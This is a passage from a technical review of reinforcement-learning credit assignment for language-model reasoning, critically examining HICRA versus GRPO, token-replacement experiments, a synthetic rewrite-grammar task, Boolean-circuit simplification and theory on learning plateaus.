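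This affects one of the main pieces of evidence for HICRA. Wang and colleagues report that it kept semantic entropy, the diversity of Strategic Grams, higher than GRPO did, which they take as a sign of wider strategic exploration. But the same list of Strategic Grams determines which tokens get the bonus and which phrases count towards the entropy. GRPO would make phrases with a slightly bad record less common, while HICRA keeps many of them in use, so the phrases could stay more varied without any improvement in planning. Higher entropy isn't guaranteed, since the bonus could also make one phrase dominant, but it is close to what the formula would produce by itself, so the case for HICRA has to rest on accuracy.

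### Results against GRPO

Wang and colleagues compared HICRA with GRPO on five language models and two vision-language models, which also take images as input. The table shows their results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks for the language models and four visual reasoning benchmarks for the vision-language models. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model | GRPO average | Average gain from HICRA | Smallest | Largest |
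|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 65.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.7 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.5 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| MiMO-VL-Instruct (vision) | 55.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (vision) | 44.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 2.9 |

HICRA's advantage over GRPO is clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base. GRPO raised the model's average from 29.4 to 44.6 per cent, while HICRA raised it to 48.7, with a gain on every benchmark. For the Llama model, HICRA did better than GRPO on four benchmarks and worse on two, and most of the differences were small. For MiMO-VL, HICRA's largest lead over GRPO was 7 points on MathVista, but nearly half of that came from GRPO lowering the model's score from 77.0 to 73.7.

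The published tables contain some oddities. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems, the printed gain is 5.4 points, but the two scores, 73.1 and 68.5, differ by 4.6. More seriously, four of HICRA's six scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base are identical to those of Open-Reasoner-Zero, another training recipe in the same table. Both score 18.8 and 14.8 on two years of AIME problems, 80.2 on MATH-500 and 45.9 on an olympiad set. Coincidence is unlikely, especially on AIME, where each score averages 32 attempts at every problem, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. If both rows are right, HICRA's average is only 0.3 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

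The tables also don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs. As a rough guide, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with the DAPO recipe and report an average of 42.5 per cent over three benchmarks, plus or minus 1.35. If HICRA's results vary about as much, chance would seldom produce a gain of 4 points but could easily produce the gains for Llama and Qwen2.5-VL.

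Two details of the set-up make it harder to attribute even the larger gains to planning. The grader accepted only boxed answers, so a method that improved formatting would also have scored better. Wang and colleagues also doubled the maximum response length during training whenever more than 20 per cent of responses hit the limit. If HICRA's bonus led to longer responses, its limit may have been doubled sooner.

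The gains also don't match the phase account. It implies that models with little or no execution phase should benefit most from extra planning credit, since planning limits them from the start. Three such models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the two vision-language models, had average gains of 4.4, 1.0 and 2.1 points, no better as a group than those of the two base models. The comparison is loose because the vision benchmarks are different and strong models have less room to improve.

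### More randomness everywhere

Wang and colleagues tested whether HICRA helps simply because it keeps the model trying alternatives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO plus entropy regularization, which adds a reward for uncertainty on every token. Token entropy rose as intended, but responses grew uncontrollably long and validation accuracy stagnated below both GRPO and HICRA. The final average over six benchmarks was 34.5 per cent, compared with 38.5 for GRPO and 42.2 for HICRA.

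Most of the shortfall against GRPO comes from MATH-500, where the regularized model scored 57.4 per cent and the GRPO model 77.6. On the other five benchmarks, the two differ by less than a point on average. It's odd for a model to keep up with GRPO on hard competition problems and fall 20 points behind on an easier set, and a lack of strategic exploration wouldn't obviously explain it.

The test shows that encouraging this much randomness across all tokens didn't help, but it doesn't establish that planning tokens are the right ones to favour, because the two methods differ in more than their choice of tokens. Entropy regularization rewards uncertainty whether or not a rollout succeeds, whereas HICRA's bonus scales with the advantage and disappears when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. A weaker entropy term might also have hurt performance less.

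In a separate experiment on MiMO-VL, HICRA ended with better validation accuracy than GRPO, but the share of training problems solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) soon levelled off at about the same value for both.

### Separating planning from extra credit in general

A more direct control would give the same bonus to random tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which each token's advantage was multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Average benchmark scores were close to those of ordinary GRPO, at 51.1 per cent against 51.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, 56.8 against 57.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 47.8 for both methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Uneven credit alone therefore doesn't seem to help.

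But random positions change from one rollout to the next, so no particular word benefits consistently. HICRA always favours the same phrases. Two further controls would separate its effects:

- The same bonus for a list of equally common phrases unrelated to strategy. If this worked as well as HICRA, the planning content of the list wouldn't matter.
- Stronger credit and stronger blame for planning tokens, which in the 25 per cent group would mean 0.90 and −0.30. These average to zero, so this version would concentrate learning on planning without paying for the phrases themselves.

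Results from other methods suggest that planning phrases aren't the only useful target. Li and colleagues' own method blanks out each token in turn, measures how much the model's prediction of the final answer changes, and shifts credit towards the tokens with the largest effect. It keeps the total credit constant, so it has no built-in bonus. Its average scores were 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO's on the three models. In their printed example, it favours symbols that the answer depends on, many of which Wang and colleagues would count as execution.

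In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues scaled up the advantage of either tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot or tokens whose probabilities had barely changed, by at most 15 per cent. The two versions averaged 45.1 and 44.9 per cent respectively, against 42.5 for the baseline. The paper presents this as an exploratory test on one model. Even so, if boosting either of two opposite sets of tokens helps, an improvement from boosting planning tokens is weak evidence that planning was the bottleneck.

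Softer blame may also help without a phrase list. *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activity across rollouts to find unusual reasoning. Its method, HARA, gives unusual reasoning more credit in correct rollouts and less blame in wrong ones, with weights that average to one within each group. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over five benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 55.1. These scores mix single-attempt accuracy with pass@16, so they aren't comparable with HICRA's.

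Researchers also disagree about which tokens deserve more credit. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the model's attention patterns to identify planning-like tokens and gives them more credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives smaller weights to the tokens that most affect the outcome, the reverse of Li and colleagues' rule.

There seem to be no independent replications of HICRA. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit methods, restates the original paper's findings, and neither Li and colleagues nor the HARA study uses HICRA as a baseline.

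### Changing credit partway through a run

HICRA applies the same α throughout a run, so its results can't show whether planning credit matters more at one stage than another. A method that always favours planning could work even if planning and execution improved together from start to finish.

A more specific prediction of the phase account is that extra planning credit should help more late in a run than early, while extra execution credit should help more early than late. To test this, researchers would use an ordinary GRPO run to choose the boundary between phases, then train with each kind of credit only before or only after that point, for equal numbers of steps and with several seeds. All the runs would need to continue to the same final step, because an early improvement has more time to build on itself.

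Some methods already vary credit over time, though for other reasons. *Not only where, But when* (2026) points out that most credit methods choose among tokens within a single update. Its own method allocates credit over the whole of training. Meng and colleagues switched on their two boosts only at steps 100 and 150, but didn't compare these runs with ones that had the boosts early.

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens in failed rollouts. The reduction is largest early in training and fades as the model becomes more confident. Since planning phrases tend to appear where the model is uncertain, this probably protects planning most at the start, the opposite of the timing the phase account suggests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 63.7 per cent before training to 68.6 per cent after. The gain includes everything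 the model learned in the run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the timing.

### Replacing a few tokens in finished solutions

HICRA also assumes that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the improvement, and replacement experiments support this assumption. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems and ran its GRPO-trained version on the same text. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case they inserted the trained model's choice. These replacements made up about 4 per cent of tokens and raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent. The trained model by itself scored 19.3 per cent, so the replacements recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 77 to 109 per cent.

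Meng and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the SimpleRL recipe. On the 2024 AIME problems, inserting an average of 38 of the trained model's tokens into each of the base model's responses raised accuracy from 8 to over 25 per cent. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered accuracy from 25.5 to about 8 per cent. These few token choices were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the gain.

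Few of the replacements look like planning phrases, however. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements from successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75 per cent were ordinary changes of wording, 12 per cent were formatting, and only 2.6 per cent were opening or reflective words such as "Wait". Some of the ordinary words may belong to phrases on Wang and colleagues' list, or may reflect a strategic choice that can't be identified from any list, so the low figure doesn't rule out a large role for planning. Shen and colleagues used a broader word list in their replacement experiment and found a much larger share of planning words.

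The effect of "Wait" depends heavily on context. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write the word at fixed kinds of position, such as in place of a heading after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. The trained model uses the word often, but in places where it helps. HICRA's bonus is a much weaker intervention than forcing a word, and it still depends partly on success, but it also favours a listed phrase wherever the phrase occurs.

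Replacement experiments compare a finished model with its starting point, so they cannot show when the important choices changed. The result would look the same whether execution improved first, planning improved first, or both improved together. Taking the replacement tokens from a series of checkpoints would show how much of the gain was available at each stage and which kinds of token produced it.

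Meng and colleagues tracked checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-7B more simply, by measuring how far each one's predictions differed from the base model's on a fixed set of final solutions. The differences grew throughout training, fastest at the small share of positions that changed most. The set of strongly changed positions came to resemble the final set slowly at first, then rapidly near the end. This is compatible with a late shift in what the model learns, but the measurement doesn't separate planning from execution, and a threshold for "strongly changed" can make steady growth look sudden.

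## Phases in a task where every step can be checked

In ordinary solutions, researchers have to judge from the wording which tokens express the strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this by using an artificial task in which a program can classify every step the model writes. They also trained the model from scratch, so they know exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning.

### The rewrite grammar

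The task uses strings of letters. A grammar lists the longer strings that each letter stands for, and a contraction replaces one of those strings with its letter. In the paper's example, dff contracts to b, ae to c, and bc to a. A model could therefore reduce bae to a in two steps, first contracting ae to get bc and then contracting bc. The program sorts every contraction into one of four types:

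- A primitive contraction applies one rule, such as dff → b.
- A macro contraction does the work of several successive contractions at once, such as bae → a, which skips bc.
- A parallel contraction applies separate rules at the same time, such as dffae → bc.
- A spurious contraction is anything else, such as bae → b, which no combination of the three rules allows.

The training grammar has 20 letters, each standing for one to three strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to more than one letter. The model is a 12-layer transformer with about 40 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained it on random chains of primitive contractions and their reverse, expansions. These chains contained no macro or parallel contractions and led to no particular goal.

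For reinforcement learning, a program picks a letter, expands it several times and gives the model the resulting word. The model must reduce the word to the original letter, writing one line per step. For example, one solution reduces ndiq to qiq, then to qs, then to a. The reward is 1 if the final letter is right and the lines are properly formed and connected, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether each step obeys the grammar, so a solution with an invented step can still earn full reward.

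The model can write at most 256 tokens per solution. At Difficulty 1, the shortest solution made of primitive contractions fits. At Difficulty 2, the shortest such solution is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. Difficulty 1 made up 60 per cent of the training problems, and Difficulties 2 and 3 made up 20 per cent each. The tests also included Difficulties 4 and 5.

### From single steps to shortcuts

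Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved problems above Difficulty 1, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The table shows how many of the 16 test problems at each level it solved at least once:

| Difficulty | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training with GRPO, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The base model solved none of 32 problems, but with so small a test set, that result is compatible with a true solve rate of up to about 9 per cent. Still, the base model had 64 times as many attempts, so sampling luck alone does not explain the gain.

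The base model also failed on six of the Difficulty 1 problems, where primitive contractions are enough. Its pretraining had mixed contractions with expansions at random, so part of what it learned early on was probably just to keep shortening the word.

Early in the run, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and increased steadily. Late in the run, accuracy rose most on the hardest problems, which the model could solve only by skipping steps. This pattern links the change in method to the change in accuracy more closely than a count of planning phrases can.

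The crossover came before iteration 12,500 if we measure it by work done rather than by number of contractions. A macro contraction replaces at least two primitive ones, so when the two types are equally common, macros already do at least two thirds of their combined work. The change was gradual, taking about 7,500 iterations from the first rise in macros to the point where they became more common than primitive contractions.

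The program can also distinguish new shortcuts, or macro rules, from repeated ones. Discovery of new macros peaked around iteration 10,000, and by the end of the run most of the macros in the model's solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar delay between discovering solution patterns and using them reliably in the number puzzle Countdown. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested it on puzzles with five. The model soon produced most of the possible solution patterns at least once, but it took much longer to use them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

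### Why GRPO filters out invalid shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions in the same way, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. Both methods produced many shortcuts. A large share of those from rejection fine-tuning remained spurious throughout, while a growing share of GRPO's were valid.

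The difference isn't obvious from the reward, which is the same for both methods. The proposed explanation is that GRPO also learns from wrong solutions. Take any feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut. In a group of $G$ rollouts, let $n$ be correct, and let the feature appear in $k^+$ of the correct rollouts and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain the feature, with the formulas given earlier for correct and wrong rollouts, gives

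$$k^+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}} - k^-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}} = \sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The bracket contains the feature's rate among correct rollouts minus its rate among wrong ones. The factor in front is the same for every feature in the group.

The experiment used groups of four rollouts. Suppose two are correct, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. A valid macro that appears in both correct rollouts and neither wrong one gets a total advantage of 2 × (1 − 0), or 2. A spurious contraction that appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones gets 2 × (0.5 − 1), or −1. GRPO therefore makes the macro more common and the spurious contraction less common. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the two correct rollouts and trains on everything in them, including the spurious contraction.

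This contrast is only part of the explanation, because rejection fine-tuning also selects. In the example, the spurious step appears in three of the four rollouts but only one of the two that remain after filtering. Imitating those two would therefore tend to make it rarer. More generally, if $p$ is the success rate and $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the feature's rates among correct and wrong rollouts, filtering changes its frequency by

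$$f^+ - [\,p f^+ + (1-p) f^-\,] = (1-p)(f^+ - f^-)$$

This has the same sign as the GRPO push. Abdulsalam and colleagues also derive that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods push the model in the same direction. The methods' different results must therefore come from small groups and repeated updates. For example, when all four rollouts are correct, the model learns nothing from their rewards under GRPO, but rejection fine-tuning trains it to imitate all four, including any spurious steps that happened to do no harm.

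GRPO's filtering also works only if invalid steps fail more often than valid ones. That is likely if the model has to work out the target letter, since an invented step usually leads to a word that reduces to something else. But if the model can see the target, it could jump to it in one invented step and earn full reward every time. The paper's main text describes a prompt containing only the starting word, but its appendix adds the target. If the target was visible, the low rate of spurious steps needs another explanation, such as the penalty for drifting from the base model.

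*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proves a similar result for ordinary solutions. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, GRPO on average makes correct reasoning more common. The strength of the effect depends on the gap between the two success rates. Suppose half of the rollouts have correct reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time. These rollouts have an average advantage of 0.61 if flawed reasoning succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but only 0.08 if it succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

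Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the model's answers came to depend less on its written reasoning, and on 17 the reasoning became less self-contained. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning improved accuracy by a similar amount. In the rewrite task, by contrast, the solution consists of the written steps.

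### What pretraining has to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data by changing a weight that controlled how strongly the generator favoured contractions over expansions. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the chance of a contraction was 25 per cent at a weight of 1 and 57 per cent at a weight of 4. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions during reinforcement learning. At higher weights, these shortcuts appeared earlier and in larger numbers.

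A higher weight makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a dataset with about the same overall share of contractions as the weight-2 data but fewer in a row. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the weight-1 model, so consecutive contractions mattered more than the overall frequency of contractions. This makes sense because a macro replaces contractions that follow one another.

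Chained practice may also matter simply because it makes complete solutions common enough for the model to earn some reward and start learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how important that can be. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding 3 to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly alone but never solved a test problem that combined them, and GRPO did not improve two of them.

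A few examples of combined operations changed this. With 100 such examples, one of the two stuck models, Qwen3-1.7B, succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts before GRPO and 45.2 per cent after it. The model that improved without such examples, Gemma-3-1B, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts each. Very few successes may therefore be enough to start learning.

Other studies disagree about how well reinforcement learning can combine skills by itself. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues started from a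 large pretrained model, which may already have learned similar combinations. The rewrite grammar removes that doubt, but only for a small model and an artificial task.

### Boolean circuits in a larger model

In the rewrite grammar, each macro is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised the ones that earned reward. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify Boolean circuits. A circuit is a series of logical operations, or gates, on values that are either 0 or 1. A primitive step removes one gate. Given $g_1 = B \oplus B$ and $g_2 = A \oplus g_1$, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1", the model can first work out that $g_1$ is always 0 and then that $g_2 = A$. A macro simplifies $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$ directly to $A$.

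The researchers replaced the gates' names with arbitrary tokens so the model couldn't rely on simplifications it had seen in pretraining. They fine-tuned it on examples that removed one gate at a time, then ran GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens. At the easiest of five levels, a solution made of primitive steps fits within the limit. The next four levels require the model to save one, two, three and four lines, respectively.

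The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 easiest test circuits but rarely solved any at the four harder levels, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at those levels with only 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro and contained no invalid steps.

New variable names in every circuit ruled out memorised strings. The table shows how often the trained model applied each type of macro correctly on circuits where it was possible ($\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ "or" and $\neg$ "not"):

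| Macro | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | no | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | no | 0 of 11 |

The model had learned general operations and extended them to one new case. In the first three macros, the part in brackets always has the same value, so the model can drop it. The last macro doesn't work this way, and the model never used it. The model therefore did gain a new ability, but it was narrow and close to what the training circuits required.

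The circuit results confirm that reinforcement learning can produce valid shortcuts in a larger model. Because they cover the model only before and after GRPO, they don't show whether the model improved at single steps first.

### What carries over to ordinary reasoning

The rewrite experiment gives good evidence that a model can first rely on single steps and later combine them. It is weaker evidence for the full order of format, execution and planning. The model had already practised the notation during pretraining, so there was little room for a format phase. Macros also differ from the planning phrases in earlier studies, and the task has no direct equivalent of "let's try a different approach". Macro contractions could be a more advanced form of execution, much as a person who is good at algebra may skip lines because the routine is familiar, without choosing a better strategy.

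The two settings also differ in how solution length changes. Hard rewrite problems require compression to fit the token limit, so successful solutions get shorter relative to the work they do. Reasoning models often write more as training goes on, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that responses often shrink early in a run even without a length penalty.

A tight limit on response length has a similar effect in ordinary mathematics. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted longer responses as wrong. The average response shrank from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy over four benchmarks fell only from 56.9 to 55.3 per cent. Accuracy on AIME problems fell more, from 28.9 to 24.8 per cent. The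 researchers also saw fewer redundant "self-reflections" with related length rewards. Pressure to shorten responses can therefore reduce language that others treat as a sign of planning.

The limit and the mix of problems may also have determined the order of the phases. At the start, most of the available reward came from Difficulty 1, where single steps were enough. At Difficulty 2, the base model solved one of 16 test problems within 64 attempts. If it solved that problem only once and training problems were similar, only about one group of four in 256 would have contained a correct solution. The model would have learned nothing about shortcuts from the other groups. According to the theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a wide gap in difficulty can by itself cause a long plateau.

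Without the limit, macros would have had a much smaller advantage, since a long solution would have earned the same reward as a short one. They could still have helped a little, because fewer steps leave fewer chances for error. The design doesn't explain everything, however, because rejection fine-tuning used the same limit and problems but found fewer macros and reused them less.

Evidence from other tasks with checkable solutions is mixed on whether models learn planning last. In Countdown, Park and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with solutions such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), where the model must write the first operation before working out the complicated part that follows. The models learned balanced solutions, which split the work into two equal parts, sooner and more reliably. This fits the idea that looking ahead is harder to learn than carrying out a calculation.

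Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the reverse order. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic problems by working either forwards or backwards, with the method in each example chosen at random. Each method suited one of two types of problem. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model learned which method to use within about 40 steps, while its calculations kept improving well after that. Accuracy on the longer problems rose from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent, mostly because the model chose the better method more often. It already knew both methods before the run, so it only had to learn when to use each.

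## What sets the boundaries between phases

The order of learning can differ between tasks, so something besides the algorithm must help set it. Wang and colleagues report that execution improves before planning, and they explain this order as a moving bottleneck. A single calculation error can ruin a whole solution, which gives the model a strong signal to make routine work reliable first. After that, they argue, weak planning limits the model. But a bad plan also ruins a whole solution, so this argument alone doesn't explain why execution should come first.

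### A toy model of the bottleneck

A small model shows what else the explanation needs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a response earns reward if its format is right (probability $f$), its routine work is right ($e$) and its strategy works ($s$), and suppose the three are independent. The success rate is then

$$J = f \cdot e \cdot s$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies the same multiplication to the steps of a solution, as in the 30-step example earlier.

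Let each probability $p_i$ be a logistic function of its own trainable parameter $\theta_i$, so that $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. The push on each parameter is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = J(1-p_i)$$

so the weakest factor gets the largest push. A small update moves each parameter in proportion to its push, and the effect on $J$ is proportional to the push again. Each factor's share of the improvement therefore depends on the square of its push.

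| | Format | Execution | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Push at the start | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Share of the improvement | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Push if format alone rises to 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Share of the improvement | under 1% | 25% | 75% |

Format leads at the start. If format then rises to 0.98 while strategy and execution stay the same, success rises from 1.8 to 17.6 per cent. Strategy then leads rather than execution, because the model was already better at execution. The bottleneck argument alone therefore predicts that format leads first, followed by strategy.

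Even that handover produces a distinct format phase only if format learns much faster than execution and strategy. If all three parameters learn at the same speed, the weakest factor stays the weakest, and format contributes more than either of the others throughout. By the time format reaches 0.98, the other two have reached it too. If format learns 100 times faster, it reaches 0.98 when execution has risen only to 0.65 and strategy to 0.38. A large difference in speed is plausible because the same answer tag works for every problem.

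Execution can come next if problems share routine skills but need different strategies. Suppose format is already at 0.98 and there are ten strategies, each suited to a tenth of the problems. Every problem trains execution, but only a tenth train any given strategy. The push on execution is almost six times as large as that on each strategy, and execution accounts for about 77 per cent of the improvement.

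How often the model tries a good strategy also matters, but a low rate favours execution only if the rate differs between problems. If all problems are alike, a low $s$ shrinks every push equally. Suppose the model picks a working strategy 90 per cent of the time on half of the problems and 1 per cent of the time on the rest. Execution improves through the easier half, and the push on it is about 37 times as large as the push on the strategy for the harder half. That strategy would improve late in the run, as the planning phase requires.

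The reported order therefore requires that format and routine skills carry over between problems, and that good strategies are specific to some problems and rare at the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues may have found the reverse order because their model already used both of its methods often.

There is some evidence that different problems teach some of the same skills. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, compared the updates that correct solutions to different problems would make to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The updates from easy problems had similar directions, while those from problems the model never learned had directions unlike those of any other group. This fits the assumption about shared skills, though the comparison covers whole solutions and doesn't separate routine tokens from strategic ones.

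### Why hard problems wait for easier ones

Huang, Wen and colleagues develop a theory of how easy problems help with hard ones in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. In their task, the model must apply a list of $L$ operations, in order, to a starting state. For example, the state could be a row of five cards, and each operation a rearrangement of the row. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise.

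The model is a one-layer transformer with two parts. An attention layer looks up the next operation in the list, and a second layer applies it to the current state. The second layer already performs single operations almost perfectly, and training doesn't change it. The attention layer starts by spreading its weight evenly over the whole list, so the model has to learn to focus on the next operation.

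On a long list, this starting model does about as well as guessing at random among the $d$ possible states, so it is right about once in $d$ attempts. Most of its successes are luck, so rewarding them teaches it almost nothing about where to look. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks exponentially with $L$ once the list is long enough.

Their formula for the gradient uses $\Delta$, the gap between the model's probability for the right next state and its probability for an unrelated wrong one. If the model seldom confuses the operations in the list, then

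$$J_L \approx \frac{1}{d} + \left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{gradient} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

This is the toy model's $J(1-p)$ again, with $L$ identical factors. At $\Delta = 0.5$, the gradient expression equals 0.016 for a list of 5 operations and about $10^{-14}$ for a list of 45. At $\Delta = 0.95$, it equals 0.039 and 0.005. A model that has practised on short lists can therefore start to learn from long ones. In reality, $\Delta$ is lower for longer lists because there are more operations to tell apart, so this comparison slightly overstates the gradient for long lists.

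The expression peaks at $\Delta = L/(L+1)$, where the success rate is about 40 per cent for 5 operations and 37 per cent for 45. The model therefore learns most from problems of a given length when it solves a bit more than a third of them, and little when it solves almost none or almost all.

### How the gap in difficulty sets the length of a plateau

Training sets usually mix difficulties. Huang and colleagues represent this with a series of problem lengths, each $R$ times the one before, that appear equally often in training. They call a length visible once the model solves 1 per cent of problems of that length, and mastered once it solves 99 per cent. The plateau lasts from when one length is mastered until the next becomes visible.

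Theorem 5.1 covers large gaps, where $R$ grows without limit as $d$ grows. The plateau is then

$$T^{\text{visible}}_{k+1} - T^{\text{mastered}}_{k} = \tilde{\Theta}\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) d^{\,C_B-1}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the longest length and $\eta$ is the step size. The constant $C_B$ measures how sharply the second layer responds to an operation it recognises, and it is also the shortest length in the mixture. The tilde means the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

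Theorem 5.2 covers moderate gaps, where $R$ is at least 2 but stays below a fixed constant. The plateau is then much shorter:

$$T^{\text{visible}}_{k+1} - T^{\text{mastered}}_{k} \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) d^{\left(1-\frac{C_B}{C_B+R}\right)C_B-1}$$

In both cases, the rise from visible to mastered takes at most about $(L_{\max}/\eta)\,L_{k+1}$ steps. When the gaps are large, the rise is much shorter than the plateau, so the reward curve looks flat and then jumps.

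Dividing one plateau by the other gives a speed-up of at least $d^{\,C_B^2/(C_B+R)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the total time to master the longest problems improves by the same factor. If $C_B = 6$, $R = 3$ and $d = 100$, the speed-up is $100^4$, or 100 million. Doubling $R$ to 6 reduces it to a million. These figures only show how steeply the formula varies, because the theorems describe the limit of very large $d$.

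With a moderate gap, the shorter problems still give a strong signal when the longer ones become learnable, so the model progresses smoothly from one length to the next. With a large gap, the model has almost perfected the shorter problems before the longer ones become learnable. Until then, it has to keep improving from the tiny signal left in problems it nearly always solves.

The proofs depend on several assumptions:

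- The operations form a non-abelian simple group. This means, among other things, that their order matters. Exactly one operation leads from any state to any other.
- Applying operations from the list in a wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never gives the right final state.
- The model already performs single operations almost perfectly, and its attention starts out uniform.
- Training uses a plain policy-gradient method instead of GRPO, and follows the exact average gradient in small steps, with no sampling noise.

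The third assumption, that execution is reliable, limits what the theory can explain about phases. The theory's boundaries therefore lie between shorter and longer problems, not between execution and planning. Huang and colleagues also note that their setting can't represent planning or search. But the theory does show that a mixture of problems can produce separate stages even when the model is learning a single skill.

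Other assumptions can remove the flat start. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* proves that training time grows with the square of the solution's length, not exponentially, if correct steps always give a large enough advantage over wrong ones. This assumption may suit language models better, since they often recover from mistakes, whereas one wrong operation in Huang and colleagues' task almost always makes the answer wrong.

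### Tests on small and large models

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer. For convenience, they replaced the operations with additions on a circle of 96 positions. The order of additions doesn't matter, which breaks one of the theory's assumptions, though they expect the effect to be mild for lists of five or more.

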